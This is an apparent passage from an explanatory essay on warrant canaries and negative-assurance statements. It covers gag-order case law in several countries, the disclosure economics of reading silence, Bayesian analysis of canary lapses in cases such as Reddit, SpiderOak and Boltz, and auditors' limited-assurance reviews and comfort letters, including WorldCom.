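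A district judge in California, Susan Illston, struck down the gags in 2013. While the government's appeal was pending, Congress wrote the changes from *Doe* into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, and the district court then upheld the amended rules. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, affirmed that decision in *In re National Security Letter*. According to Sumar, the court treated the gags as restrictions based on the content of speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that they met it. It dismissed the argument for an even higher standard as "meritless".

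That ruling removes much of the advantage Wexler hoped for. She had suggested that compelled canaries would probably face strict scrutiny while gags alone might not. In the Ninth Circuit both would now face it, and the gags have already survived. A company could still argue that the government must separately justify forcing it to lie, even if it can justify requiring silence. But the courts hearing that argument would be ones that have accepted the government's need for secrecy.

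Twitter instead asked before it published. On 7 October 2014 it sued over the reporting rules that the Justice Department had agreed with Google, Facebook and other companies that January. Besides the bands, those rules imposed a six-month delay on every report and a two-year delay for the first order on any new product or service. Twitter hadn't signed the agreement, but the government told it that the terms applied anyway because it was "similarly situated". Twitter complained that, because the bands began at zero, it apparently couldn't even report having received nothing.

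Just Security suggests that Twitter had a commercial reason for wanting to report zero orders. Most posts on Twitter are public, so intelligence agencies probably had less need to demand its data than an email provider's, and reporting "0–999" made it look the same as companies with hundreds of orders. Suing early also had tactical advantages. A company that publishes a canary and then fights over its removal is likely to face the government in court while a real investigation is at stake, without knowing the facts the government cites. By suing first, Twitter limited the case to whether a company may truthfully say it has received no orders, but for the time being it gave up the chance to argue that the government was making it lie.

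Congress changed the rules while the case was under way. The USA FREEDOM Act lets companies under a gag choose among reporting formats. The most detailed format breaks requests down by type in bands of 1,000. Others use bands of 500 and 250. The format with the narrowest bands combines all national security requests for a year in bands of 100, so a company in the lowest band can say only that it received between 0 and 99.

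In March 2023, the Ninth Circuit held in *Twitter v. Garland* that the government could prohibit Twitter from publishing the exact numbers of national security requests it had received in the second half of 2013. The judges, who had read classified evidence, applied strict scrutiny and reasoned that exact figures could show foreign adversaries which platforms the government was watching and which it wasn't. In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by the company, by then renamed X Corp. That left the ruling in place but didn't endorse its reasoning.

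Whether a company may report zero depends on whether it has received any orders at all. A ban on exact figures also covers an exact zero, so by the court's reasoning a company that already reports some orders in bands probably can't single out the kinds it has never received. That casts doubt on whether Apple could lawfully report a band for all its national security requests while separately denying that it had received any order under Section 215. A company that has received no orders is in a better position, because the statute's reporting formats are for companies under a gag and it isn't under one. The court did not decide whether such a company may say "zero", whether it may stop saying it after its first order, or whether the government may force it to keep saying it.

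### Australia, Britain and Canada

Australia's 2015 law on retaining communications data introduced a special warrant for identifying journalists' sources. Boing Boing's *Australia outlaws warrant canaries* (2015) quotes the clause that makes it an offence to disclose information about the "existence or non-existence" of such a warrant. A canary about these warrants is therefore illegal from the day a company first publishes it, even if no warrant has arrived. The government never has to force anyone to lie, because the law already bars everyone from confirming or denying that a warrant exists.

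An Australian blogger immediately tested the clause. fourcultures' *Data retention* opens with a notice that no journalist information warrant exists for the site, and that publishing the notice may make its author liable to two years in prison. The wording Boing Boing quotes is narrower than its headline. It covers journalist information warrants, and a 1995 interception law has a similar clause for interception warrants. Neither clause is a general ban on denying other kinds of secret government demands, though a company would want to check every relevant statute before publishing a broad denial.

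British law leaves more room to publish a canary in the first place. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a company that receives a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to give the state access to data, must not disclose the notice's existence or contents without permission from the Secretary of State. The ban doesn't mention non-existence, so a company without a notice appears free to say it has none. If a notice then arrived and the company removed the statement, the government could argue that the company had disclosed the notice's existence. The company would have to rely on the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, rather than on the First Amendment and strict scrutiny. The state may restrict the Convention right for national security where the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

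Canada may soon face the same question. Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would give the government wider powers to demand data and keep its demands secret, according to Windscribe's *Warrant Canary*. Windscribe, a Canadian company that sells a service for hiding users' internet traffic, campaigns against the bill and describes its powers in harsh terms. In mid-2026, it reported that the bill was moving quickly through Parliament but was "still not law".

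Windscribe updates its canary daily. In it, the company denies that anyone has ever compelled it to log users' activity, hand over data or encryption keys, or build a back door, or that it has received a gag order about any of these. If the updates stop, readers should "assume something has changed", but they won't know which of the five denials is no longer true. The company says that it won't log users under C-22, that the government could require it to do so only through an order aimed specifically at Windscribe, and that the canary is how users would know about such an order. This unusually clear promise is also close to a written admission that stopping the canary would communicate the order, and that admission could hurt the company if Canada's final secrecy rule covers indirect disclosure. Windscribe is also preparing ways to leave Canada before it would have to comply.

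### Disclosure by design

Companies can also signal through their products. Wexler calls it "disclosure by design" when a system is built so that a secret order will have a visible effect. Login alerts, which notify users when someone opens their account, are a step towards this. A provider could also send such alerts when its staff retrieve customer data for the police.

Wexler's example is a tripwire that notifies users whenever anyone accesses their stored data. A provider that receives a secret order can retrieve the data and trigger the notice, or it can disable the tripwire first. To detect disabling, a user hires an outside firm to request the data regularly and check that the notice is still sent. If it isn't, the user can suspect a secret order even though no one has made a written statement. As Wexler notes, the tripwire is only as trustworthy as the provider running it, which is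 also true of a written canary. A provider could, for example, build a tripwire that sent notices for the outside firm's tests but not for police access.

A change to a security design can serve the same purpose. The founder of Wickr, a private messaging service, said its architecture left the company with nothing to hand over if subpoenaed. If the government forced Wickr to weaken the system, experts who could compare the old and new designs might work out what had happened. But Wickr's code wasn't public at the time, so outsiders would have had to rely on the company withdrawing its claim.

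To stop this kind of signalling, the government would have to prevent companies from building such systems months or years before it had an order to serve. American courts usually let the government regulate conduct that also carries a message if its reason is unrelated to the message. Wexler argues that this rule wouldn't help the government here, because the purpose of restricting the design would be to stop what it communicates. Wexler's argument has force against a ban on tripwires, but less against a law requiring every provider to keep its data accessible to investigators, because the government could defend such a law as a way to obtain evidence. A British technical capability notice works similarly.

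The closure of Lavabit, the email service that Snowden used, shows how a company can send a signal while under a gag order. Its founder, Ladar Levison, had advertised the service as secure against secret monitoring. In the summer of 2013 he received a series of government orders for customer records and was barred from telling anyone about them. Lavabit later told an appeals court that the government had wanted its customers and business partners to go on believing that the system was secure. Levison instead shut the service down and posted a message saying that the First Amendment was supposed to let him speak out in such a situation, but that Congress had passed laws to the contrary.

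Journalists understood within hours that Levison had received a secret demand, but they disagreed about what kind. Kevin Poulsen of *Wired* guessed a national security letter (NSL) or a search or eavesdropping warrant. Declan McCullagh of CBS News thought a court order more likely, reasoning that an NSL can't be used for future surveillance, so shutting down would have achieved nothing. A canary that denied each kind of order separately could have narrowed this down. But a shutdown is much harder to dismiss as a clerical slip than a missing canary is, because Levison gave up his business to send the signal. Courts never had to decide whether the shutdown itself was an unlawful disclosure. The contempt ruling against him, which an appeals court upheld in April 2014, concerned his delay in complying with the orders.

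Apple sent a less drastic signal of this kind in Britain. In February 2025 it withdrew Advanced Data Protection from UK users. This optional setting encrypts most iCloud data so that even Apple can't read it. Two weeks earlier, the *Washington Post* had reported that the British government had served Apple with a technical capability notice demanding access to such data. Apple didn't confirm the notice, and repeated that it had never built a back door into its products. Readers who had seen the newspaper report could connect the two events, but from the withdrawal alone they could only have guessed at the reason.

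## What does it mean when the statement stops or changes?

When a regular statement is missing, the reader has to work out whether the speaker was unable to make it, chose not to, or forgot. Economists have mostly studied the deliberate choice, using models of sellers who can show buyers proof of quality or withhold it. Two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* and Milgrom's *Good news and bad news*, explain why buyers in such models should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

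Suppose inspectors give every restaurant in a city a certificate with a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each grade is equally common. An owner can display the certificate or hide it, but can't forge one. Diners first assume that a restaurant that displays nothing is average, a 3. That assumption underrates restaurants with a 4 or a 5, so their owners display their certificates. The restaurants that might still be hiding theirs have grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. Owners with a 3 now do better by displaying, which lowers the average of the rest to 1.5, and owners with a 2 then follow. Only the 1s are left, so diners who follow the reasoning take a missing certificate to mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

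A negative-assurance statement in effect distinguishes only two cases, problem and no problem, so the argument has only one step. Every speaker without the problem says so, so readers conclude that anyone who stays silent has it.

The argument assumes that the speaker has the information and that readers know this. It also assumes that the speaker loses nothing by speaking and cannot lie, and that readers know what the speaker would like them to believe. In practice, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

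### Speakers with nothing to report

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting theorist Ronald Dye dropped the condition that everyone knows the speaker is informed. In his model, a company's manager may have received no news, and a manager without news can't prove it. Suppose that inspectors never visited 50 of every 100 restaurants in the city, and that the other 50 are split equally among the five grades. If owners with a 1 or 2 hide their grades, 70 of every 100 restaurants have empty windows, and their average grade is about 2.6. An owner with a 3 still gains by displaying the certificate, but an owner with a 2 does better by hiding it, so the unravelling stops there. An empty window is then only mildly bad news, because the average behind it is only slightly below the citywide average of 3.

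If inspectors missed only 10 restaurants in 100, owners with a 2 would display their certificates, and the average score among restaurants with empty windows would fall to about 1.7. Jung and Kwon (1988) studied this relationship in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. When outsiders think a manager is more likely to have news, the manager can hide less of the bad news.

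A legal ban on speaking weakens the inference in the same way if it applies whether the speaker has good or bad news. Australia, for example, bans disclosing the "existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant, so if every website obeys, readers can infer nothing from silence. An American gag order binds only its recipients, so the silent companies are those with orders and those that never bothered to make a statement. Most companies have never published a canary, so the lack of one means very little. But a company that has promised a statement every month has few innocent reasons to stay silent.

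People are sometimes less suspicious of silence than theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment with a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose or withhold it before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback, and senders hid bad news because they expected this. In an article on the same theme, VoxEU, a site where economists write for a wider audience, urged policymakers to help customers understand "the sound of silence".

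In a repeated game, receivers can use feedback to learn what the silent senders were hiding and adjust. But someone who misreads a missing canary may not learn the truth for years, or ever, because a gag order hides it. Readers who are too trusting or too suspicious therefore have little chance to correct themselves.

### How often would a lapse mean an order?

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on simple carelessness. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of receiving a secret order in any publishing period. If it receives one, there is an 80% chance that it lets its canary lapse and a 20% chance that it publishes anyway. If it receives none, there is still a 5% chance that it misses the deadline through neglect. By Bayes' rule:

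P(order | lapse) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

Over 10,000 such periods, orders arrive in 100 and lead to 80 lapses, while neglect causes another 495. A reader who assumes that every lapse means an order will be wrong about six times in seven. Threatpost's *Canary Watch Project Runs Its Course* made roughly that assumption when it said that "one can assume" a secret order once such a statement disappears, although it also warned that canaries aren't definitive.

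If the company cuts its neglect rate from 5% to 0.5%, neglect causes only about 50 lapses in the 10,000 periods, and the chance that a lapse means an order rises from 14% to about 62%. If the company instead always let the canary lapse after an order but still forgot 5% of the time, that chance would rise to only about 17%. A canary publisher who wants readers to take a lapse seriously should therefore start by preventing missed renewals, for example with a calendar reminder.

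The reader's prior matters for a lapse too. Suppose a newspaper has reported that investigators are interested in the company, so the reader puts the chance of an order at 10% instead of 1%. A lapse then raises that chance to 64%, even with a careless publisher's 5% neglect rate.

### The false alarms at Canary Watch

Canary Watch, a tracking project that EFF ran with the Freedom of the Press Foundation, NYU Law, the Calyx Institute and Harvard's Berkman Center, showed how common neglect was. According to EFF, the site opened with 11 canaries, had 50 within four months and listed almost 70 after a year, with requests to add dozens more. The organisers had hoped to spot removals, but they found that canaries often changed for no apparent reason.

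Some publishers renewed their canaries days or weeks late, and others posted one and never updated it. Some canaries moved to new web addresses without notice, some disappeared along with the whole website, and some disappeared while the site stayed up and later returned unchanged. Publishers also made small changes to grammar or wording that could have been a lawyer's signal or routine editing. EFF said that all this caused "numerous false alarms" and concluded that, while the gag orders lasted, readers of a changed canary had to rely on speculation and circumstantial evidence.

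EFF didn't publish the number of false alarms, so nobody can calculate a neglect rate from its account. But with about 70 canaries on the list, even a 5% rate would produce three or four false alarms in each round of renewals. Under the assumptions above, actual orders would cause fewer than one lapse per round.

The partners closed the project in 2016 and called it a success. Because they were ending a regular service that warned of secret orders, they had to add that no court or government had asked them to stop. EFF argued that internet users could now do the monitoring, and cited how quickly news had spread when Reddit's canary disappeared that spring. That was probably too optimistic, because Reddit has an enormous and inquisitive audience, and a smaller publisher's canary can disappear without anyone noticing for weeks.

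### What observers made of the best-known cases

In 2014, Apple dropped from its transparency reports the statement that it had never received an order under Section 215. Either such an order or the Justice Department's new reporting bands could explain the change. Two years later, a reader commenting on Techdirt's *Reddit's Warrant Canary On National Security Letters… Disappears* recalled the theory that a company reporting in bands can't also say "never", but had found nothing newer on the question. The timing fits both explanations, so the removal is weak evidence of an order.

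Pinterest's change was easier to interpret. From July 2013 its quarterly transparency reports included the line "National Security: 0". In 2015 the figure became "0-249" and the reporting period became half a year, both of which match the legal format for companies with something to report. EFF saw a "strong implication" that Pinterest had received a request, because otherwise it could have gone on reporting zero. This seems right, since carelessness can explain a missing line but is unlikely to produce a new one in exactly the legal format. A cautious lawyer might still have adopted the bands before any request arrived.

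In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit stated that, as of 29 January 2015, it had never received an NSL, a foreign-intelligence order or any other classified request for user information. It left this statement out of its report for 2015, which it published on 31 March 2016. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, told users that "even with the canaries, we're treading a fine line", and pointed them to a brief that Reddit and other companies had filed in support of Twitter's lawsuit over the reporting rules.

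Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, wrote the next day that "Reddit has received a National Security Letter." This went further than the evidence. The old sentence covered three kinds of request, so even a reader certain that Reddit had received one couldn't tell which. Techdirt also pointed out that Reddit was then arguing in court about whether companies had a right to publish such statements, which could be reason enough to leave one out. Huffman's reply fits either explanation. It is still a reasonable guess that Reddit had received an order, because a company that has received nothing and is fighting for the right to say so would seem to have good reason to keep saying it.

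Schneier also asked what anyone could do with the information. An NSL can concern one user or millions, and readers didn't know how many were affected, whether Reddit was fighting the order, or how long the secrecy would last. One commenter on Techdirt suggested that, because a canary like Reddit's can warn only once, the government could send a company an unimportant order, wait for the canary to disappear, and then send the one that mattered.

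SpiderOak's case shows how hard it is to retire a canary without suggesting that a secret order has arrived. In August 2018 the storage company announced that it was replacing its canary with a transparency report, and people on Reddit took this as a sign of an order. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, at first thought that the canary "seems to have worked", because a company switching voluntarily would have explained why. SpiderOak then published an explanation. Schneier answered that a changed canary amounts to a dead one, that SpiderOak either had an NSL and was pretending otherwise or had misunderstood how canaries work, and that no one knows which.

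A commenter on Schneier's blog, who said he worked for SpiderOak, insisted that the canary was still online and wrote that the company had received no "NSL, warrant, or subpoena". Other commenters didn't believe him. One doubted that an ordinary employee would know, since earlier recipients of NSLs had been unable to tell their staff. Another noticed that the latest signed statement had no date or news headlines, so the three signatories could have signed it at any time in the previous six months.

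These readers assumed that any change to a canary means the worst, however the company explains it. This rule protects them when the authorities have forced a company to invent an excuse, but it also means an honest company can never change its format without alarming them. SpiderOak's new transparency report listed zero NSLs, an explicit denial. If the company had received one, it could have let the canary expire without comment, so it would not have needed to publish a false zero unless someone compelled it. Innocent confusion is therefore the more likely explanation, though readers who think the government can compel such lies will give the zero less weight.

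The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave a reason for removing its canary. On 26 February 2024 Pablo Pettinari, a web developer there, removed a picture of a canary from its website, along with a sentence saying that no agency anywhere had ever contacted the foundation in a way it had to keep secret. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, found his note in the public record of changes to the website's code, where he wrote that the foundation had received "a voluntary enquiry from a state authority that included a requirement for confidentiality".

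Nobody outside the foundation seems to have noticed the removal for weeks, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Foundation removes warrant canary after ‘voluntary enquiry from a state authority’*. When the news spread, the price of ether, the network's currency, fell by more than 2%, in what was already a bad week. The canary's statement was much broader than Blockworks' description of it as a sign that the foundation had never received a subpoena, and a polite confidential letter was enough to make it false. Mike Selig, a lawyer, said that such voluntary requests to cryptocurrency foundations were extremely common. Without Pettinari's note, readers would have had little reason to suspect such a mild request. They might also have dismissed the removal as a mistake, because the foundation had taken the canary down in error once before, in 2018 according to The Block and in 2019 according to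 Blockworks.

The most recent case, described in Protos' *Did Bitcoin bridge Boltz silently warn of a government takeover?*, is Boltz, a service that moves bitcoin between different payment networks. Boltz signed a canary on 31 May 2026 and promised another by 30 July, but missed that date. On 3 August it shut down its swaps, and it later blamed months of "AI-assisted probing" by attackers who found weaknesses faster than its small team could fix them. On 5 August it published a new canary with a valid signature and a recent Bitcoin block hash, saying that it had received no requests for information from anyone.

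Boltz had told readers to "assume the worst" if a renewal was late, and some did. Adam Simecka, a persistent critic, claimed that a government agency had taken over the service and that the story about attackers was a cover. A defender replied that someone has to renew the canary by hand and that a team "fighting for survival" had forgotten. The shutdown came four days after the missed deadline, so it can't explain the lapse, but the preceding months of attacks could.

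The dispute is partly about how to read a late renewal. In the calculation above, with the 5% neglect rate, suppose 90% of forgetful companies publish a valid canary within a week of missing the deadline, but only 10% of companies with an order do. The chance of an order then falls from 14% while the canary is missing to about 2% after the late renewal. If the authorities could make half the companies with orders publish a false renewal, the chance after a late renewal would be about 8%. Simecka in effect thinks the authorities can nearly always do this, so the new signature proves nothing. Readers who share that view have no reason to consult canaries at all, since the same authorities could have compelled the earlier ones.

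Later events fit the simpler account. On 12 August, Kilian, Michael and Karl (2026) said in *UPDATE ON THE FUTURE OF BOLTZ* that several attacks had succeeded and that the company had borne the losses. This isn't independent evidence, since a captured company could have issued the same statement. The three also handed over to a new team, which The Defiant's *Boltz Founders Exit as Unnamed Bitcoin Group Agrees to Take Over* described as an unnamed group. Readers now don't know who will sign the next canary or whether that person has any reason to be candid.

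The public accounts of these six cases contain no official confirmation of a gag order. Only the Ethereum Foundation admitted that a confidential request prompted its change, and that request was voluntary.

| Case | What changed | What observers inferred | What became known later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2014 | A sentence about Section 215 disappeared | An order, or an effect of the new reporting bands | Nothing that decides between them |
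| Pinterest, 2015 | "0" became "0-249" | At least one national security request | No confirmation |
| Reddit, 2016 | A new report left out the denial | An NSL | No confirmation; the chief executive spoke only of a "fine line" |
| SpiderOak, 2018 | The company began replacing its canary with a transparency report | An NSL, or a badly handled change of format | The company explicitly denied any order |
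| Ethereum Foundation, 2024 | The canary disappeared from the website | A government investigation, possibly routine | The developer's note described a voluntary, confidential enquiry |
| Boltz, 2026 | The renewal came six days late | A government takeover, or forgetfulness | A valid renewal denied any requests; the founders blamed attackers and left |

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, removed a statement with much less confusion. Its canary was a list of seven things it had never done, such as handing over encryption keys or installing police equipment on its network. One was that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure. In 2017 it ended its service to the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, and for two years it kept the line with a note explaining what had happened. After it also dropped the forum 8chan in August 2019, Starzak and Paine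 announced the line's removal in *2019年上半期2019透明性レポートおよび「令状のカナリア(warrant canary)」に関する最新情報*, the Japanese edition of the company's transparency update. They conceded that the company could have argued that 8chan was a different matter, but thought it wrong to pick apart the words of a commitment in order to keep it.

Cloudflare was under no gag order, so it could explain the change. Because it published its denials as a list, readers could also see which one it had removed and that the other six remained.

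### How other people's answers fill the gap

A company's silence can become more informative when other people speak. In February 2025, Apple withdrew encrypted iCloud backup in Britain without confirming that a technical capability notice was the reason. In March, Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025) published a letter that he and four other members of Congress had sent to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance. They told it that Apple's decision "confirmed" the notice, since the company "presumably would not do this" unless it felt compelled.

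They had more evidence than the withdrawal and the newspaper report that preceded it. The tribunal had scheduled a private hearing for 14 March, and journalists reported that it concerned a challenge by Apple. The press connected all these events, so they aren't fully independent evidence, and if the first report had been wrong, the others would have been much weaker evidence. Still, one explanation covers all of them, and a rival explanation would have to account for the country, the timing and the hearing together.

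Wyden's staff also asked the companies. Wyden (2025) reported the replies in a letter of 28 July 2025 to Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence. Apple said that if it had received a notice, British law would bar it from telling Congress. Google gave essentially the same answer. Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, replied on 17 March that "we have not received an order to backdoor our encrypted services".

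Meta's denial showed that at least one company without a notice was willing to say so, which made Google's answer look worse. If all three companies had given the conditional answer, readers would have learned nothing. Open Rights Group's *Senator calls for US to pressure UK over Attacks on Encryption* (2025) reported that Google had "refused to deny" receiving a notice. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Washington Post (2025) that Google's answer sounded "a little bit like a cry for help", though he allowed that the company might just be careful.

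After the *Post* published its story on 29 July, a Google spokesman told the paper, "We haven't received a Technical Capabilities Notice." Open Rights Group had changed its headline by 31 July. If Google's denial is true, and nothing suggests otherwise, the suspicion was a false alarm. Google could have repeated its earlier answer at no legal risk, so a false denial would have been pointless. It had apparently been free to deny receiving a notice when Wyden's staff first asked, more than four months earlier, but hadn't done so.

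Google's behaviour illustrates why unravelling fails, because the company had good news and withheld it. Suppose that 10% of large technology companies have received a notice and that those companies never deny it. If half of the others deny it when asked, a company's refusal to answer raises the chance that it has received a notice from 10% to about 18%. If 95% of the others deny it, a refusal raises the chance to about 69%. Green and the campaigners read Google's answer as if nearly every company without a notice would say so. Google's later denial is a reason to assume next time that a smaller share would.

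Once Meta and Google had denied receiving a notice, Apple was the only one of the three that hadn't. The *Post* wrote in passing that Apple "has said it received such a demand", but according to Senator Ron Wyden, Apple gave only the conditional answer. Wyden's account is more specific and fits the legal ban on disclosure. In July 2026, Wyden's office (2026) still credited the press with revealing the demand.

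Their denials may cause problems for Meta and Google later. Neither company promised to repeat its denial on a schedule, but journalists and senators can ask again. If either company then returns to the conditional answer, it will in effect have withdrawn a canary. A lawyer who foresaw this might well have advised Google to always give the conditional answer.

Governments can raise the same suspicion by answering only some questions. The British embassy told Wyden's office that the Investigatory Powers Act couldn't force companies to make a British copy of data already held in the United States. It didn't rule out an order to store new American customers' data in Britain, and despite several requests it gave no assurance that Britain couldn't use its hacking powers against Americans. Wyden treated those omissions as grounds for concern. Such omissions are weaker evidence than a company's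 refusal, because a diplomat may avoid interpreting a statute for reasons unrelated to a secret plan. The Home Office avoided the problem by telling the *Post* that "we do not comment on operational matters", an answer it could give in every case.

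## What do auditors promise when nothing has come to their attention?

A canary publisher decides what to check, how to word the statement and what to do when it is no longer true. Auditors have much less freedom because published standards cover all three. In most countries, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues these standards. Its ISRE 2410 applies when a company's own auditor reviews the company's half-year or quarterly accounts, and its ISAE 3000 covers most other kinds of information, such as water use. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, has its own standard for quarterly reviews, AS 4105.

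### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines two levels of assurance by engagement risk, the risk that the accountant gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. This is close to the chance of missing a problem, 1 − d in the earlier formula. Reasonable assurance requires the accountant to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk as long as the assurance is still "meaningful", which means likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". The standard sets no number for either level, so two clean statements at the limited level can rest on quite different amounts of work.

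For limited assurance, the standard requires the accountant to identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely to arise and design checks for them. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must also assess the risks and study the company's internal controls, the routines meant to catch errors and fraud. As well as asking staff about the controls, the accountant must confirm that they exist and, if the conclusion relies on them, test whether they work.

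If something suspicious turns up during the lighter work, the accountant must investigate until they can decide whether it causes a material misstatement. They therefore can't stop at the first sign of trouble and still issue a clean statement.

The materiality threshold is the same for limited assurance as for a full audit. ICAEW's *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)* explains that accountants do fewer tests for limited assurance but plan around the same risks and the same threshold. They set the threshold by judging what would affect readers' decisions. For a profitable company, auditors often start from about 5% of annual pre-tax profit and then consider the nature of each error, since even a small one can matter if it turns a loss into a profit. A $2 million error that would be material in a full audit is therefore also material in a review, but the reviewer is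 less likely to find it.

The lighter work gives the accountant too little evidence to vouch for the figures. The accountant can report only whether the checks turned up any problems, so the wording is negative. The American version, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, is "we are not aware of any material modifications that should be made" to the figures. ISAE 3000 also requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work done and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than the fuller work would have given.

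### A quarterly review, step by step

Suppose an American lawnmower maker, Fenwick Tools, expects a pre-tax profit of $40 million this year. Its auditor sets materiality at $2 million. Before work starts on the quarter to 30 June, the auditor and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) agree in writing that the auditor will carry out a review and give no opinion.

The auditor starts with last year's audit files, which show that Fenwick once recorded some sales too early. The auditor then looks for anything odd using what accountants call analytical procedures, comparing the quarter with the previous one and with the same quarter last year, then breaking revenue down by month and product line. Most lines have moved by a few per cent, but ride-on mower sales rose 60% in June.

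The auditor also asks management about subjects listed in AS 4105, including unusual transactions, deals in the last few days of the quarter, letters from regulators, and any fraud that managers know of or suspect. The finance director explains that a retail chain ordered its mowers early. In a review, the auditor ordinarily doesn't have to check such an answer against other evidence, but must consider whether it is reasonable. Because the sales came in the last three days of June and the company has made this kind of mistake before, the auditor talks to the sales staff and reads the contract. It lets the chain return unsold mowers until September, so Fenwick has recorded $1.5 million of profit too early.

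The auditor has also noticed that Fenwick set aside $0.9 million too little for warranty repairs. Neither error reaches $2 million alone, but under AS 4105 the auditor must add them together, and they total $2.4 million. Fenwick corrects the mower sales and leaves the warranty figure as it is. Management then signs a letter stating, among other things, that it has disclosed all side agreements and that the remaining errors are immaterial. With $0.9 million uncorrected, the auditor can issue a clean statement, which doesn't mention the mower sales.

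If the chain's right to return them had been in a side letter that the finance director hid, the review would probably have missed it. In a full audit, the auditor might have written to the chain to confirm the terms of the sale. In a review, the auditor doesn't seek such confirmations or inspect the underlying records, and ordinarily doesn't write to the company's lawyers about lawsuits. The main protection against a secret side letter is a statement, signed by management, that no side letters exist.

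A company that is about to fail can also get a clean review. The PCAOB states that a review is not designed to find reasons to doubt a company's survival. If the auditor finds such reasons anyway, the report can stay clean as long as the company adequately discloses the danger in its accounts.

Fenwick's shareholders may never see the statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires an auditor to review each quarterly report before the company files it. But the company has to file the auditor's review report only if it says publicly that a review took place. A missing review report in an American quarterly filing therefore means almost nothing, like a missing canary at a company that never published one.

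### Letters to underwriters

Companies also obtain negative-assurance statements when they sell shares or bonds to the public, mainly for the underwriters, the banks that buy the securities and resell them. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the underwriters if the offering document contained a material falsehood. An underwriter has a defence if it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the document. For audited accounts, which carry an expert's authority, it only has to show that it had no reasonable grounds to disbelieve them.

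The company's auditor helps with this investigation by writing a comfort letter under PCAOB standard AS 6101. In it, the auditor confirms its independence from the company and reports which figures in the offering document it has traced to the accounting records. If it has reviewed the latest quarterly accounts, it can add that nothing came to its attention to suggest that they need material changes. It can also give negative assurance about the period between those accounts and a cut-off date a few days before the letter, for example that it knows of no increase in long-term debt or fall in sales.

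The auditor can give this second kind of assurance only if fewer than 135 days have passed since the end of the last period it audited or reviewed. After that, it can only list the procedures it carried out and what it found. AS 6101 also forbids the auditor from saying there has been no "adverse" change, because that word has no agreed meaning in accounting. The letter is for the underwriters and others with a similar legal defence. It states that nobody else should rely on it, so an investor who buys the bonds usually doesn't see it.

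The company's lawyers, and usually the underwriters' lawyers, write a companion letter about the rest of the document. They state that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the document contains a materially false or misleading statement. They base this on reading contracts and board minutes and reviewing the draft with managers, auditors and bankers. They exclude the accounts and other financial data and say they have not independently verified the facts. The letter is a statement about their own beliefs, which lawyers distinguish from a legal opinion, such as one that the company validly issued its shares.

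The underwriting agreement normally makes both letters a condition of the sale, so the company pays its auditor and lawyers to write them. The underwriters want the information, but they also want evidence that they investigated, in case investors later sue. A letter can therefore be worth paying for even if the underwriters learn nothing new from it.

### WorldCom's clean review

The telecommunications company WorldCom reported a profit of $130 million for the first quarter of 2002, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, reviewed the accounts. On 25 June 2002, WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded $797 million of that quarter's running costs as investment, along with about $3.06 billion in 2001. Most of this was money it owed other telephone companies for the use of their networks. If WorldCom had recorded these amounts as running costs, it would have reported a loss in both periods.

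Andersen said that WorldCom's finance chief had not told it about the transfers or consulted it on how to account for them. The firm withdrew its review of the quarter and its audit of 2001. A review depends on managers' answers, so it is especially vulnerable to this kind of concealment. But Andersen's audit had missed the same scheme, so the case is weak evidence that limited assurance in particular was to blame.

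The banks that sold WorldCom's bonds in May 2000 and May 2001 also had comfort letters from Andersen covering the unaudited first quarter of each year, and they argued that they were entitled to rely on those letters. In December 2004 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a comfort letter doesn't give unaudited figures the legal standing of audited ones, so the banks would have to persuade a jury that their own investigation had been reasonable. Citigroup had already settled, and the other banks settled after the ruling. Together they paid about $6 billion. An underwriter could still use a comfort letter as evidence that it had investigated, but using the letter in place of an investigation was now a large risk.

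### What backs the statement

A review's credibility comes mostly from the standards and oversight the auditor works under. Because the standard is published, outsiders know roughly what work the auditor did. The auditor must also document that work, so an inspector or a court can later compare the file with the standard and find evidence if the auditor signed without doing the checks.

Independence rules bar auditors from holding financial interests in their clients, but the client still pays the fee. American listed companies must put the audit committee in charge of hiring the auditor, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts. This helps, but an auditor who wants to keep the client still has a reason to avoid confrontation. A similar concern applies to outside specialists, such as a hydrologist who checks a water report. Following changes to the profession's ethics rules, the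 IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on using such experts, effective 15 December 2026.

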